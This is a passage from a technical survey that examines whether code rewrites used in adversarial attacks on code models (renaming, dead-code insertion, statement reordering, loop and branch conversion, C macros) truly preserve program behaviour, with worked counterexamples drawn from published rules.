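whenever accessₚ(d) is defined. To construct a reference to a field, the tool follows the same path as the compiler, outwards through the enclosing classes and then upwards through superclasses. If the path turns upwards at class `C` and finds the field in a superclass `S`, the reference `((S)C.this).x` will reach it even where `x` alone would not. Often a shorter form, such as `this.x` or `super.x`, is enough.

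Java has no qualified name for a local variable. In the example where Eclipse changed 23 to 42, no reference could reach the renamed local because the field shadows it, so the tool has to refuse the renaming.

A tool that handles only the usual cases can construct a wrong reference. Schäfer considers a class that imports the constant `PI` from Java's `Math` class and also has a field `myPI`. If someone renames `myPI` to `PI`, uses of the imported constant have to become `Math.PI`. But if the class also has an integer field called `Math`, the `Math` in `Math.PI` refers to that field and the program does not compile, so the reference has to be `java.lang.Math.PI`. The IntelliJ editor used `Math.PI` in this case, and the resulting program did not compile.

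The method is fast enough for ordinary use. *Sound and Extensible Renaming for Java* (Gąsienica, 2009), a set of seminar slides on the work, gives total times of 1.4 to 3.3 seconds on a web server of about 100,000 lines. An attack that uses the method must query the model with the adjusted program, since the added qualifiers are part of the input.

### Repairing captures with name-fix

Schäfer's method keeps the new name and changes the references that the renaming would otherwise break. The name-fix algorithm of Erdweg and colleagues changes the names of the declarations that capture them. It takes the name graph of the original program and the transformed program, which may contain captures, and then works in rounds:

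1. Resolve every name in the transformed program to get its name graph.
2. Compare the two graphs. A capture is a use from the original program that now has a different declaration, or a use that the transformation added and that refers to a declaration from the original.
3. Give each capturing declaration a fresh name, and rename the uses that are meant to refer to it.
4. Start again with the new program, and stop when a round finds no captures.

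After the faulty renaming, Cohen's first function is `int f(int y) { return y + y; }`. The original graph links the second `y` in the sum to the global, but the new graph links it to the parameter. name-fix therefore gives the parameter a fresh name, such as `y0`, and uses the original graph to find the parameter's own uses. The result, `int f(int y0) { return y0 + y; }`, is correct, and the global keeps its new name.

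Fixing one capture may reveal another, so more than one round of renaming can be necessary. Suppose a transformation inserts code that reads a global `x` into the inner of two nested blocks, each of which declares its own `x`. The first round renames the inner block's `x`. The inserted code then refers to the outer block's `x`, which the second round renames.

Erdweg and colleagues prove that name-fix always terminates, that its output contains no captures, and that it leaves a program without captures unchanged. Name-fix does not guarantee that every name has a declaration, so the output may still fail to compile. It also needs the whole program. *Modular Capture Avoidance for Program Transformations* (2019) extends the approach to separately compiled modules by passing externally visible renamings on to dependent modules.

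This kind of repair can remove the name that an adversarial attack chose. If an attack renames a local variable to `limit` and the variable captures a use of a global `limit`, name-fix would give the capturing declaration, here the local variable, a fresh name. The word that was supposed to mislead the model would then be gone. An attack that can choose among thousands of names would do better to reject the candidate and try another.

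### Bugs in refactoring tools

Refactoring tools are a useful guide to how hard renaming is, since they are meant to change code without changing its behaviour and their developers have had years of bug reports to learn from. In *Renaming For Everyone*, Misteli (2021) calls Rename the most commonly applied refactoring and describes existing implementations as faulty and too restrictive.

Oliveira and colleagues tested the refactoring tool Rope on TextBlob, a Python library of just over 3,000 lines. They applied 1,152 refactorings and used a type checker to look for new errors. They reported 29 bugs, a few of which also affected the editors PyCharm or PyDev. Some bugs left occurrences of the old name in place. Renaming a method could leave its calls unchanged, and renaming a variable in a class could leave the old name in a function's default arguments. Because of a bug in PyCharm, refactoring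 a project's own method also affected library methods of the same name.

Rope also accepted Python keywords as new names. Of 317 attempts to rename a field or method to a keyword, 316 introduced new errors, all because of one missing check, so the results for legal names are more informative. When the researchers renamed fields to existing method names and methods to existing field names, 69 of 317 attempts (22%) introduced new errors. They chose these names to provoke clashes, so ordinary renamings probably fail less often. However, a type checker would not detect a capture like the one that makes `clip(50)` return 50, because both variables hold numbers.

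In response to one report, Rope's developers said that users are responsible for choosing a suitable new name. In an adversarial attack, the user is a search program that picks names for their effect on a model, so the attack itself has to check that each name is suitable.

Yasuhara and Hayashi (2026), in *Formalizing and Automating Fine-Grained Move Refactorings Across Methods*, provide more recent evidence from Java. They built a tool that moves statements from one method to another, a change that often forces it to rename variables. They applied it 28,587 times in ten open-source projects, and 1,263 of the results (4.4%) did not compile. Two of the largest causes involved names:

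- In 250 cases, the tool moved a declaration into a scope that already had a variable of the same name. Yasuhara and Hayashi list these under variable shadowing, but the compiler rejected them because of a duplicate declaration, which is a name collision.
- In 202 cases, the compiler could not find a name. This group includes faulty renamings, though the published count does not separate them from other causes.

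One of the faulty renamings came from the code meant to prevent clashes. A method had a local variable called `iterator` and also called a method `iterator()`. The tool renamed the variable to `iterator1` but also changed the call to `iterator1()`. This is the same mistake as changing `n->n` to `p->p`, even though the tool had access to the full program structure.

These were all compilation failures. Captures that compile are harder to count. Erdweg and colleagues looked for capture in nine programs that generate Java or web code from questionnaire descriptions. Most of the nine were written by the developers of the underlying tools, and eight were prone to capture. Giving a question a name such as `container` was enough to break some of them, and a few of the resulting programs ran but silently skipped questions when saving the answers.

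### Can an attack rename without semantic analysis?

Yefet and colleagues claim in the DAMP paper that renaming needs no semantic analysis. This is wrong for renaming in general but nearly right for DAMP, which renames one local variable at a time and so avoids most of the problems with fields, methods and overriding.

Renaming a local variable almost always preserves semantics if the new name is not a keyword and does not occur anywhere in the function, and the attack changes exactly the occurrences that bind to the variable. A declaration that could capture one of these occurrences would normally have to be inside the function, where nothing else has the new name. The renamed variable therefore has nothing to capture either. In C, this reasoning applies to the code after macro expansion. ALERT's restrictions on new names are close to these conditions.

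Java has a rare exception, because a class inside a method can inherit a field whose name appears nowhere in the method:

```java
int m() {
    int n = 23;
    return new Base() { int get() { return n; } }.get();
}
```

This returns 23. Suppose `Base`, in another file, has a field `x` that holds 42. The name `x` does not occur in `m`, but if an attack renames `n` to `x`, the use inside the unnamed class refers to the inherited field and the method returns 42. In Python, the rule also does not protect callers that pass arguments by name or code that looks up local names as strings.

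Yefet and colleagues' check against existing variables is weaker than this rule. If it covers only local variables, a renamed local can still capture a use of a field. A check limited to variables would also allow a local called `Math` in a method that uses `Math.PI`. In their C# experiments, the attack built names one character at a time. This could in principle produce a keyword, but a name like `scsqbhj`, one actual result, is very unlikely to clash with anything. Attacks that look for natural names probably run a greater risk, because a word that suits a function is more likely to be in use there already.

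Applying the rule requires a parser and a record of which declaration each name in the function refers to. This semantic analysis is modest, but a script that only replaces text or tokens does not do it.

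## Inserted, reordered and restructured code

Inserting, reordering or restructuring code differs from renaming because it changes the program's operations or their order. The program may therefore behave differently even if every name still refers to the right declaration.

### Code that never runs

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) inserts two kinds of dead code: lines such as `unused_var1 = 1`, which run every time, and functions that are never called.

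Inserting code that never runs preserves behaviour under three conditions:

1. No input leads the program into the inserted code.
2. The test that keeps the program out of it has no effect of its own and always finishes.
3. The program still compiles, and the new code does not change the meaning of the code around it.

*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) gives the C example `if (sin(0.7) < -1) { printf("alert"); }`. A sine is never below −1, so the `printf` never runs. The condition is still evaluated, and the file needs a declaration of `sin` and must not have a local variable of that name in scope.

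The third condition is easy to overlook in Python. Here is the `clip` function from the discussion of renaming, with an unreachable assignment added:

```python
limit = 10

def clip(v):
    if False:
        limit = 0
    return min(v, limit)
```

`clip(50)` used to return 10 and now raises an error. The inserted assignment never runs, but it makes `limit` local throughout the function, so the last line reads a variable that has no value. An unreachable `yield` is even worse because it turns the function into a generator, so calling the function returns an object without running the body.

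In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrite whole Python repositories to test coding agents. One of their rewrites appends a method to a class, with the method's entire body under `if False`. They skip classes that control or inspect their own list of attributes, such as enumerations and classes with a custom metaclass (code that builds the class). They also skip classes that already declare the chosen method name. As described, this name check does not cover inherited names. If a class inherits `save` from its superclass, the new `save` would override it, and calls to `save` would return `None` without saving any data.

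Rare failures matter more as the number of rewrites grows. Mahmud and colleagues rewrite thousands of sites in a single variant of a repository. If a rule were wrong at one site in 10,000, a variant with 3,000 independent rewrites would contain an error with probability 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. They skip any site where they cannot establish the conditions from the code.

Java's compiler also rejects some unreachable statements. It accepts `if (false) { ... }` but not `while (false) { ... }`. One of the 51 rewrite rules in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* inserts a loop in a form that does compile: `boolean z=false; while(z){}`. Yefet and colleagues put the unused declaration in their DAMP attack at the end of the method. If the method ends with `return`, the declaration has to go before that line. This hardly weakens the attack, because other positions worked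 about as well in their preliminary experiments.

Deleting unreachable code can also break a program. *A Formalization of the Yul Language and Some Verified Yul Code Transformations* (2025) proves a property of such a deletion for Yul, a language used in compiling Ethereum contracts. The proof excludes unreachable code that contains function definitions. Code before a `break` can call a function defined after it, even though execution never reaches the definition, so deleting the definition would invalidate those calls.

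### Code that runs without observable effect

An inserted statement that does run has to meet stricter conditions. Let W(S) be everything that the statement S writes, and let Live(p) be the variables and other memory whose current values the program may still read after point p. Inserting S at p preserves behaviour if:

1. S always finishes normally, without an exception, undefined behaviour, or a jump such as `return` or `break`.
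2. W(S) ∩ Live(p) = ∅, or S restores every live value before other code can read it.
3. S performs no input or output.
4. The program still compiles, and all existing code keeps its meaning and its place in the control flow.

The following C function shows how each condition can fail:

```c
int mean(int sum, int n) {
    if (n == 0)
        return 0;
    return sum / n;
}
```

Originally, `mean(10, 2)` returns 5 and `mean(10, 0)` returns 0.

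| Inserted code | Position | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `int t = sum / n;` | start of the function | `mean(10, 0)` divides by zero |
| `getchar();` | start of the function | each call consumes a character of the program's input |
| `sum = 0;` | before the last `return` | `mean(10, 2)` returns 0 |
| `if (0) { puts("x"); }` | between `if (n == 0)` and `return 0;` | `mean(10, 2)` returns 0 |

The new variable `t` is unused, but computing its value can still fail. In Java, the division would throw an exception. In C, division by zero is undefined behaviour and the compiler may remove the unused division, so a test may miss the problem. The insertion also gives the function a division-by-zero bug, so a vulnerability detector may be right to change its answer.

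The code inserted in the last row of the table never runs, but inserting it breaks the function. An `if` without braces controls only the next statement. After the insertion, that statement is `if (0) { puts("x"); }`, so `return 0;` runs unconditionally. An inserter can avoid this by first adding braces around the original body.

Inserted code can also satisfy the second condition by restoring the values it changes. *Fool Me If You Can* (2026), which tests models that compare compiled programs, inserts 100 bytes of machine instructions that cancel out. One instruction subtracts a constant from a register and a later one adds it back. On x86 processors, both instructions also overwrite status flags, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero. The sequence is therefore safe only if it also saves and restores the flags or if no later instruction needs their old values.

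Wrapping existing code raises similar problems. Mahmud and colleagues wrap Python blocks in a `try` whose handler catches `Exception` and raises it again. They skip a block if the program has redefined the name `Exception`, since the handler might then fail. They also leave a function's docstring in place, because Python programs can read it at run time.

Yefet and colleagues note that detecting unreachable code is undecidable in general. An attacker's task is easier because the attacker chooses the inserted code and can use only forms that are known to be harmless. In ordinary C code, a declaration such as `int t = 0;` meets all four conditions if the name is fresh and declarations are legal at that point. A rule for inserting code that never runs was also among the 16 that passed Hort and colleagues' manual check. The risk is greater when the inserted code comes from a language model or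 another program, because it may contain calls and assignments that nobody has checked.

### Reordering statements

Suppose S₁ and S₂ are neighbouring statements, and let R(S) be everything that S reads. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) proves for its programming language that S₁; S₂ is equivalent to S₂; S₁ if

W(S₁) ∩ R(S₂) = ∅, R(S₁) ∩ W(S₂) = ∅ and W(S₁) ∩ W(S₂) = ∅

Each part excludes one kind of dependence. In the examples below, `x` starts at 5 and `y` at 0:

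| Dependence | Original order | Original result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| write-read | `x = 1; y = x;` | x = 1, y = 1 | x = 1, y = 5 |
| read-write | `y = x; x = 1;` | x = 1, y = 5 | x = 1, y = 1 |
| write-write | `x = 1; x = 2;` | x = 2 | x = 1 |

Compiler writers call these flow, anti and output dependences. A tool can move a statement further by swapping it with one neighbour after another and checking each pair. *Optimization and Evaluation of Nested Queries and Procedures* (2009) uses this method for database programs. A check that looks only for variables used before their definitions, like the one in Strike, targets flow dependences and can miss anti and output dependences.

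The three conditions are enough only if statements do nothing but read and write variables. Two calls that print "a" and "b" share no variable, but swapping them changes the output. A checker can handle this by treating the output stream as a variable that both calls write. Input needs the same treatment, since each read changes what the next one returns.

Exceptions need a separate condition. Consider these Java lines, where `count` is a field:

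```java
count++;
int q = 10 / d;
```

If `d` is zero, the original increments `count` and then throws an exception. The swapped version throws before incrementing, so a caller that catches the exception can read a different value of `count`. If one statement may throw, leave the function or run forever, the other must therefore have no effect that remains visible afterwards. If both may throw, swapping them can change which exception the caller receives.

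One statement can also decide whether another runs, which is called a control dependence. In `mean`, moving the division above the check for zero would make `mean(10, 0)` fail. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) therefore swaps only statements with no data or control dependence between them.

### When two names refer to the same memory

Even a complete list of dependences is no help if the checker gets R and W wrong. *Separation of concerning things* (2022), a formal account of memory access in C and C++, collects the variables that each instruction reads and writes from its text. Comparing names works when each name has its own memory location, but pointers break this assumption:

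```c
void set(int *p, int *q) {
    *p = 1;
    *q = 2;
}
```

A name-based check allows the swap because one statement writes through `p` and the other through `q`. But if a caller writes `set(&x, &x)`, both pointers refer to `x`, which ends up as 2 in the original order and 1 after the swap. This is called aliasing, and it also occurs in Java and Python when two variables refer to the same object. For example, if `xs` and `ys` are the same list, swapping `xs.append(1)` and `ys.append(2)` changes the order of its elements.

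A checker that examines only `set` cannot rule out such a caller. It can either reject the swap or examine every call in the program. The simplest safe policy is to treat any two writes through pointers as a possible conflict, but this also forbids many harmless swaps. In programs with several threads, swapping writes can be unsafe even when they go to different variables. For example, if one thread sets `data` and then sets an atomic flag `ready`, another thread may rely on that order.

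### Swapping conditions and operands

Reordering can also take place inside an expression. *NatGVD* (2025), an attack on vulnerability detectors, swaps the parts of an `if` condition if they contain no expressions with side effects, such as assignments or function calls. This rule is not sufficient. Take the following C condition:

```c
if (p != NULL && p->len > 0)
```

The condition contains no assignment or call. C evaluates `&&` from left to right and stops if the left side is false, so the program reads `p->len` only when `p` is not null. If the two sides are swapped, the program reads `p->len` first, which is undefined behaviour when `p` is null. A swap meant to preserve a safe function's behaviour would therefore add a null-pointer bug. According to the paper, its method favours sites where a change in behaviour is unlikely, which may exclude such conditions in practice.

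Mahmud and colleagues never swap the operands of Python's `and` and `or`. Swapping the operands of `+` is also risky, because `"a" + "b"` and `"b" + "a"` are different strings and a class can define `+` arbitrarily. They swap the operands of other operators only if a type-inference tool establishes that both have suitable types.

### Loops and the `continue` statement

Converting a `for` loop into a `while` loop is one of the most common control-flow rewrites. The usual recipe moves the initialiser in front of the loop and the update to the end of the body. Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Models of Code via Code Difference Reduction*, print it this way for their attack CODA. The recipe fails for this loop, which adds up the non-negative elements of an array:

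```c
for (i = 0; i < 5; i++) {
    if (a[i] < 0)
        continue;
    sum += a[i];
}
```

The conversion gives:

```c
i = 0;
while (i < 5) {
    if (a[i] < 0)
        continue;
    sum += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

In a `for` loop, `continue` jumps to the update `i++`, while in a `while` loop it jumps straight to the condition. If `a[1]` is −3, the new program executes `continue` at `i == 1` without increasing `i`, so it loops forever. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* describes this problem and excludes loops whose control flow the conversion cannot handle. Another solution is to copy the update before every `continue` that belongs to the loop, but not before those that belong to nested loops.

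The reverse conversion has a similar problem. If the last line of a `while` body is `i++`, moving it into the header of a `for` loop means that it also runs after `continue`. A loop that skips an escaped character with `i += 2; continue;` would then advance by three. The rule in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* avoids this by turning `while(P) B` into `for(;P;) B`, which leaves all updates in the body. If the condition of a `do`-`while` loop becomes an `if` with a `break` at the end of an endless loop, a `continue` in the body will skip that condition.

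Loop rewrites can also leave variables undeclared. Hort and colleagues found a published C transformation that moved a loop variable's declaration into the first of two loops, even though the second loop also used the variable.

Python's `for` loops are harder to convert because they can run over almost any collection. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) replaces them with `while` loops that use `len()` and an index. This works for ordinary lists if the loop body does not reassign the list variable, but it fails for generators, which have no length, and for sets, which cannot be indexed. With a dictionary, the converted loop may run without an error but give different values. For example, a `for` loop over `{0: "a", 1: "b"}` gives the keys 0 and 1, while the indexed version gives "a" and "b".

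Mahmud and colleagues instead use `iter` and `next`, the operations behind Python's `for` loop. They skip the rewrite if the program has redefined either name. They also add a flag to track whether the loop ended with `break`, since a Python `for` loop can have an `else` clause that runs only if the loop ended without one.

### Rewriting branches

Tian and colleagues also print a rule that replaces an `else if` with a second `if`:

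| Before | After |
|---|---|
| `if (A) { BodyA; } else if (B) { BodyB; }` | `if (A) { BodyA; } if (!A && B) { BodyB; }` |

The extra test `!A` is meant to keep both bodies from running, but the program evaluates it after `BodyA` has finished. Suppose A is `x == 0` and its body sets `x` to 1, while B is `x == 1` and its body sets `x` to 2. If `x` starts at 0, the original leaves it at 1. In the new version, A is false and B is true at the second test, so `x` ends at 2. The rule also evaluates A twice, which matters if A contains a call with side effects. Storing the value of A in a new variable before the first `if` solves both problems.

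Other branch rewrites depend on copying code to the right places. For instance, `if (A && B) X; else Y;` can become two nested `if` statements, but `Y` must still run both when `A` is false and when `A` is true and `B` is false. Mahmud and colleagues therefore copy the `else` clause to both levels.

### The rules printed for AdvCodeGen

*AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 19 rewrite rules to attack vulnerability detectors for C and C++, and gives a before-and-after example of each. Several of these examples, read literally, change the program's semantics, although the paper describes the examples as semantics-preserving.

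The counterexamples below come from working through the printed rules by hand and do not appear in the paper. The rules are schematic, and the language model GPT-4o-mini carried out the rewrites in the main experiments. Its instructions named the rule and required the program to keep passing all its unit tests, so the model may have corrected or avoided these faults. All 160 programs in the paper's separate test of single rewrites passed. The counterexamples show that the printed rules need extra conditions, but they do not show that any program in the experiments was wrong.

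| Rule | Before | After | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-to-switch | `if (c) A; else B;` | `switch (c) { case 1: A; break; default: B; }` | c = 2 runs A before and B after |
| Switch-to-if | `switch (c) { case 1: A; break; default: B; }` | `if (c) A; else B;` | c = 2 runs B before and A after |
| Switch depth | `switch (x) { case 1: foo(); }` | `switch (x) { case 0:; case 1: foo(); }` | x = 0 does nothing before and calls `foo()` after |
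| For depth | `for (...) { foo(); }` | `for (...) { for (...) { foo(); } break; }` | an initialiser that reads input runs twice |
| Temporary variable | `return x + y;` | `int tmp = x + y; return tmp;` | with `double` values 0.5 and 0.25, 0.75 becomes 0 |
| Scaling | the test `x + y > z` | the same test, with `x` and `z` each multiplied by 2.0 and then by 0.5 | with unsigned x = UINT_MAX, y = 1, z = 0, false becomes true |

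**If-to-switch.** In C, an `if` treats every nonzero value as true, but `case 1` matches only 1. The rule is safe for a comparison such as `a > b`, whose value is always 0 or 1. It fails for the common test `if (flags & 2)`, whose value is 0 or 2, so the new program would always take the `default` branch. Writing `switch ((c) != 0)` fixes this. The rule also fails if the `if` is inside a loop and A contains a `break` that exits the loop, because in the new program that `break` exits only the `switch`. For the reverse rule, the correct condition is `c == 1`.

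**Switch depth.** A C `switch` continues into the next case unless a statement such as `break` stops it. The added `case 0:;` is empty, so when `x` is 0 the program falls through to `foo()`. Adding a `break` helps in the printed example but not in every `switch`. If the original has a `default` branch, the new case would intercept an input of 0 that used to go there. If the original already has a `case 0`, the new program does not compile.

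**For depth.** The outer loop runs the initialiser and tests the condition, then the inner loop does both again. For `i = 0; i < n; i++`, this repetition is harmless. It matters in the following loop:

```c
for (c = getchar(); c != EOF; c = getchar()) { foo(c); }
```

If the input is "abc", the original passes all three letters to `foo`. The rewritten program reads "a" in the outer initialiser and then "b" in the inner one, so `foo` never receives "a". If the condition has a side effect, as `n-- > 0` does, the extra test uses up one iteration.

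**Scaling.** Multiplying an integer by 2.0 and then by 0.5 can change a program's result, because 2.0 is a `double` and moves the calculation into floating-point arithmetic. With 32-bit unsigned integers, adding 1 to UINT_MAX (4,294,967,295) wraps around to 0, so the original condition is `0 > 0`, which is false. In the new version, the sum is 4,294,967,296.0, so the condition is true.

This change can repair a vulnerability. Suppose a function uses the following check before copying `len` bytes into a buffer of `size` bytes, where both are 32-bit unsigned integers:

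```c
if (len + 8 > size)
    return -1;
```

With `size` at 64 and `len` at 4,294,967,290, the sum wraps around to 2. The request passes the check, and the copy runs far past the end of the buffer. After scaling, the sum is 4,294,967,298.0 and the function returns −1. A detector that calls the original vulnerable and the rewrite safe would be right about this flaw. Integer overflow occurs in the data that Jung and colleagues used. Risse and Böhme show an example from FFmpeg, a video-processing project, in Devign, one of the two datasets that AdvCodeGen attacks.

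AdvCodeGen's conversions between `for` and `while` loops have the problem with `continue` described above. Its rule for removing `goto` replaces a jump to a final `return x;` with an immediate `return x;`. The printed result omits the final `return`, which any run that does not take the jump still needs. Replacing `char` with `int8_t` can change values on platforms where `char` is unsigned, because values such as 200 do not fit in a signed 8-bit type. Jung and colleagues inspected failed cases and report that changing types and renaming identifiers sometimes altered a program's meaning.

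Some rules preserve semantics as printed. Wrapping the body of an `if` in `if(1)` doesn't change what the program does, and neither does adding brackets that match the existing order of evaluation. The rule for deeper `while` loops turns `while (c) { foo(); }` into `while (1) { while(c) { foo(); } break; }`. This is safe because the outer condition is the constant 1, so the program evaluates `c` as often as before.

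Jung and colleagues also measured the success rate of each rule when applied once on its own. Against a CodeT5-based detector on the BigVul dataset, the rates were 84.62% for switch depth, 79.03% for if-to-switch and 72.50% for for depth. The rule for deeper `while` loops, which is valid as printed, reached 77.78%. A high success rate therefore does not show that a rule is invalid, and readers cannot tell from these figures how many successes, if any, came from programs whose behaviour had changed.

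## Macros, scope and missing context in C and C++

Before a C compiler parses a source file, a preprocessor changes its text. It replaces each `#include` line with the contents of another file, keeps or drops lines according to conditions such as `#ifdef`, and substitutes macros, which are names that stand for other text. The compiler then works out which declaration each name refers to in the resulting text. A rewrite that looks correct in the source file can therefore be wrong in the program that the compiler translates.

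Ernst, Badros and Notkin (2002), in *An Empirical Analysis of C Preprocessor Use*, give this macro from a real program:

```c
#define mtime mailfiles[i]->mod_time
```

A function might use it in a loop:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    if (mtime > newest)
        newest = mtime;
```

A parser that works on the unexpanded text finds a variable called `mtime` and no use of `i` in the loop body. After macro expansion, the body reads `mailfiles[i]` twice. If an attack renames the local variable `i` to `k`, the macro still contains `i`, so the compiler either reports an undeclared name or, if the file also has a global `i`, accepts code that reads the wrong element.

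### How common macros are

Ernst and colleagues analysed 26 C packages with 1.4 million lines in total. A quarter of the lines expanded a macro, and 37% were subject to an `#if` condition. The first figure is an underestimate, because they left out macros from external libraries. Their programs date from the 1990s, but a recent analysis of the Linux kernel, version 6.10.1, by Spinellis, in *Macros Gone Wild*, shows that heavy use continues. The kernel has 97,054 function-like macros (macros that take arguments), and some of them do things that no C function can do:

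| What the macro does | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pastes two tokens into one | 9,693 | 10.0% |
| Uses a local variable of the calling function | 3,722 | 3.8% |
| Turns an argument into a string | 1,766 | 1.8% |
| Contains a jump such as `return` or `goto` | 234 | 0.2% |

In the older packages, pasting and string conversion were much rarer, at 0.07% of definitions, though that count includes simple constants. These percentages are shares of macros, not calls, so they do not show how often renamings would fail.

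### Macros that depend on a variable's name

In a macro definition, `#v` stands for the text of the argument `v` as a string:

```c
#define SHOW(v) printf(#v " = %d\n", v)

void report(int count) { SHOW(count); }
```

`report(3)` prints `count = 3`. If an attack correctly renames every use of `count` to `total`, the function prints `total = 3`, even though the program still compiles and every name refers to the right declaration. C's standard `assert` macro has the same property because it prints the text of a condition that fails. An evaluator may well decide to ignore the wording of such messages, but a macro like `#define LOAD(v) v = setting(#v)` is harder to ignore because it uses the name to look up a value. Renaming `timeout` to `delay` makes the program look up a different setting.

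The operator `##` pastes tokens together, so that the name in the compiled program appears nowhere in the function:

```c
#define CFG(n) cfg_##n
int cfg_port = 80;
int cfg_size = 512;

int choose(int port) { return port > 0 ? port : CFG(port); }
```

`CFG(port)` expands to `cfg_port`, so `choose(0)` returns 80. The word `port` inside the macro call does not refer to the parameter. If a script renames every `port` token to `size`, the call becomes `CFG(size)` and the code still compiles, but `choose(0)` returns 512. If the file had no `cfg_size`, the compiler would report an error. Renaming the global `cfg_port` also causes a compile error, because the macro still produces the old name.

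`SHOW(count)` and `CFG(port)` look alike, but a renamer must change the argument only in the first. For some macros, neither changing the argument nor keeping it works. With `#define ADD(n) (cfg_##n += n)`, the call `ADD(port)` expands to `cfg_port += port`. Changing the argument also changes which global the macro updates, while keeping it leaves the call using the parameter's old name, so an attack has to skip that variable.

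A macro can also use a local variable without receiving it as an argument:

```c
#define FAIL(c) do { ret = (c); goto out; } while (0)

int check(int n)
{
    int ret = 0;
    if (n < 0)
        FAIL(-1);
out:
    return ret;
}
```

Renaming `ret` to `status` normally causes a compile error, because the macro assigns to a `ret` that no longer exists. If the file has a global `ret`, however, the program compiles and `check(-1)` returns 0, wrongly indicating that the input is valid. Inserting code can cause the same fault. If an attack wraps the call to `FAIL` in a new block that declares an unused `int ret = 5;`, the macro assigns to that variable and `check(-1)` again returns 0.

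Spinellis describes a macro in the kernel's file-system code that tests `shrinker_counter` and updates a field through `bc`. Both variables belong to a function that starts more than 200 lines below the macro. The function's call to the macro passes only the word `dirty`, which the macro pastes into the field's name. Someone who reads only the call cannot tell that it depends on the two variables.

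### New names that are already macros

An attack that renames variables may pick a name that the preprocessor replaces. On Linux, GCC by default defines `linux` as a macro with the value 1. If the attack renames a variable to `linux`, the preprocessor turns `int linux = 0;` into `int 1 = 0;`, which does not compile.

The result is silent if the macro expands to another usable name. Ernst and colleagues found the definition `#define BUFSIZE bufsize` in one package. It could interact with a renaming as follows:

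```c
#define BUFSIZE bufsize
int bufsize = 512;

int too_big(int n) { return n > bufsize; }
```

Renaming `n` to `BUFSIZE` changes the function's behavior, even though C is case-sensitive and the function does not already contain that name. The preprocessor expands the parameter's new name to `bufsize`, so the parameter captures the use of the global. The comparison becomes `bufsize > bufsize`, and the function always returns 0.

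Macros can bring their own declarations, too. A common way to exchange two integers is this:

```c
#define SWAP(a, b) do { int tmp = a; a = b; b = tmp; } while (0)
```

If an attack renames `x` to `tmp`, the call `SWAP(tmp, y)` expands to code that starts with `int tmp = tmp;`. All the assignments to `tmp` then change the macro's own variable, so the values are not swapped. The program also reads an uninitialised variable, which is undefined behaviour. Many compilers accept the code, perhaps with a warning.

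A tool therefore has to know which macros are in force to apply the rule that a new name must not occur in the function. Spinellis reports that a median of 106,363 global names are visible at the top of a function in the Linux kernel. A long random name avoids most clashes, but it doesn't help with `FAIL` or `SHOW`, which depend on the old name.

### Code in inactive branches

Conditional compilation lets one file describe several programs:

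```c
int fill(int len)
{
#ifdef TRACE
    log_value(len);
#endif
    return len * 2;
}
```

When `TRACE` is undefined, the preprocessor drops the call to `log_value`. A tool that works on the preprocessed code will rename `len` only in the other two places. The default build still works. With `TRACE` defined, the code fails to compile or, if there is a global `len`, silently logs the wrong value.

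*Morpheus* (Liebig, Janker et al., 2015) describes refactoring errors that Eclipse and Apple's Xcode introduced without warning. In the Xcode example, a file declared a global variable in both branches of an `#ifdef`. Xcode renamed one declaration and the use but left the other declaration unchanged, so one configuration no longer compiled. In the Eclipse example, the refactoring was meant to move two print statements into a new function, but it left behind a third that stood between them under an `#ifdef`. With that `#ifdef` option enabled, the program still compiled but printed its lines in a different order.

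A parser that reads the raw text avoids part of this problem, because it finds the names in every branch. But programmers also put conditions around fragments of statements, a practice that Medeiros, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Discipline Matters*, describe as an aggravation for refactoring tools. An example is:

```c
#ifdef STRICT
    if (n > 0)
#endif
        count++;
```

Suppose an attack inserts `if (0) { puts("x"); }` just before `count++`. In the ordinary build this has no effect. In the `STRICT` build, the test `n > 0` now controls the inserted statement, so `count++` runs every time.

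A configurable program may have billions of configurations, too many to check one at a time. Two refactoring tools handle them together. The tool described in *Program Refactoring in the Presence of Preprocessor Directives* (Garrido, 2005) allows a use of a name to refer to several declarations, one for each compatible condition. Before renaming, it checks that the new name doesn't collide with any C entity or macro in any configuration. Morpheus attaches a Boolean formula to each part of the program to represent the configurations in which that part exists, and uses a solver to reason about the formulas. Its refactorings of BusyBox, OpenSSL and SQLite took less than a second on average. Researchers who need only one build can skip this analysis, provided they name the configuration for which they claim equivalence.

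### Why attacks cannot simply expand everything first

Running the preprocessor before the attack would remove the macros and make every name visible. Garrido and Johnson (2005), in *Analyzing multiple configurations of a C program*, note that most analysis tools preprocess the code first, so the tools' results hold for only one configuration. Garrido adds that a tool may be unable to recover the original source from the rewritten, preprocessed version.

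The larger problem for testing a code model is that expansion changes the input. Spinellis reports that preprocessing expands one kernel file from 944 lines to 88,343, and from 26 kilobytes to 49 megabytes. A model trained on ordinary source code would receive a very different kind of text. It is better to edit the original file and use the expanded version only for analysis. Garrido's tool does something similar by labelling the tokens that come from a macro, so that it can restore the macro call when it prints the result.

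### Macros that hide control flow

Macros also interfere with rewrites that rename nothing. Ernst and colleagues give this definition:

```c
#define TAINT_ENV() if (tainting) taint_env()
```

A program can use the `TAINT_ENV()` macro safely inside braces, as in `if (a) { TAINT_ENV(); } else reset();`. The braces look redundant because they enclose a single statement. If a rewrite removes them, the `else` attaches to the `if` inside the macro, which tests `tainting`. `reset()` then runs when `a` is true and `tainting` is false, and no longer runs when `a` is false. The compiler may suggest adding braces, but the code is legal.

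Another of their examples, `EXP_CHAR(s)`, compares its argument with up to three characters and evaluates it again for each comparison. A program might store `*p++` in a variable `c` and then test `EXP_CHAR(c)`. Eliminating `c` gives `EXP_CHAR(*p++)`, which can advance the pointer three times instead of once. The extra increments could introduce an out-of-bounds read.

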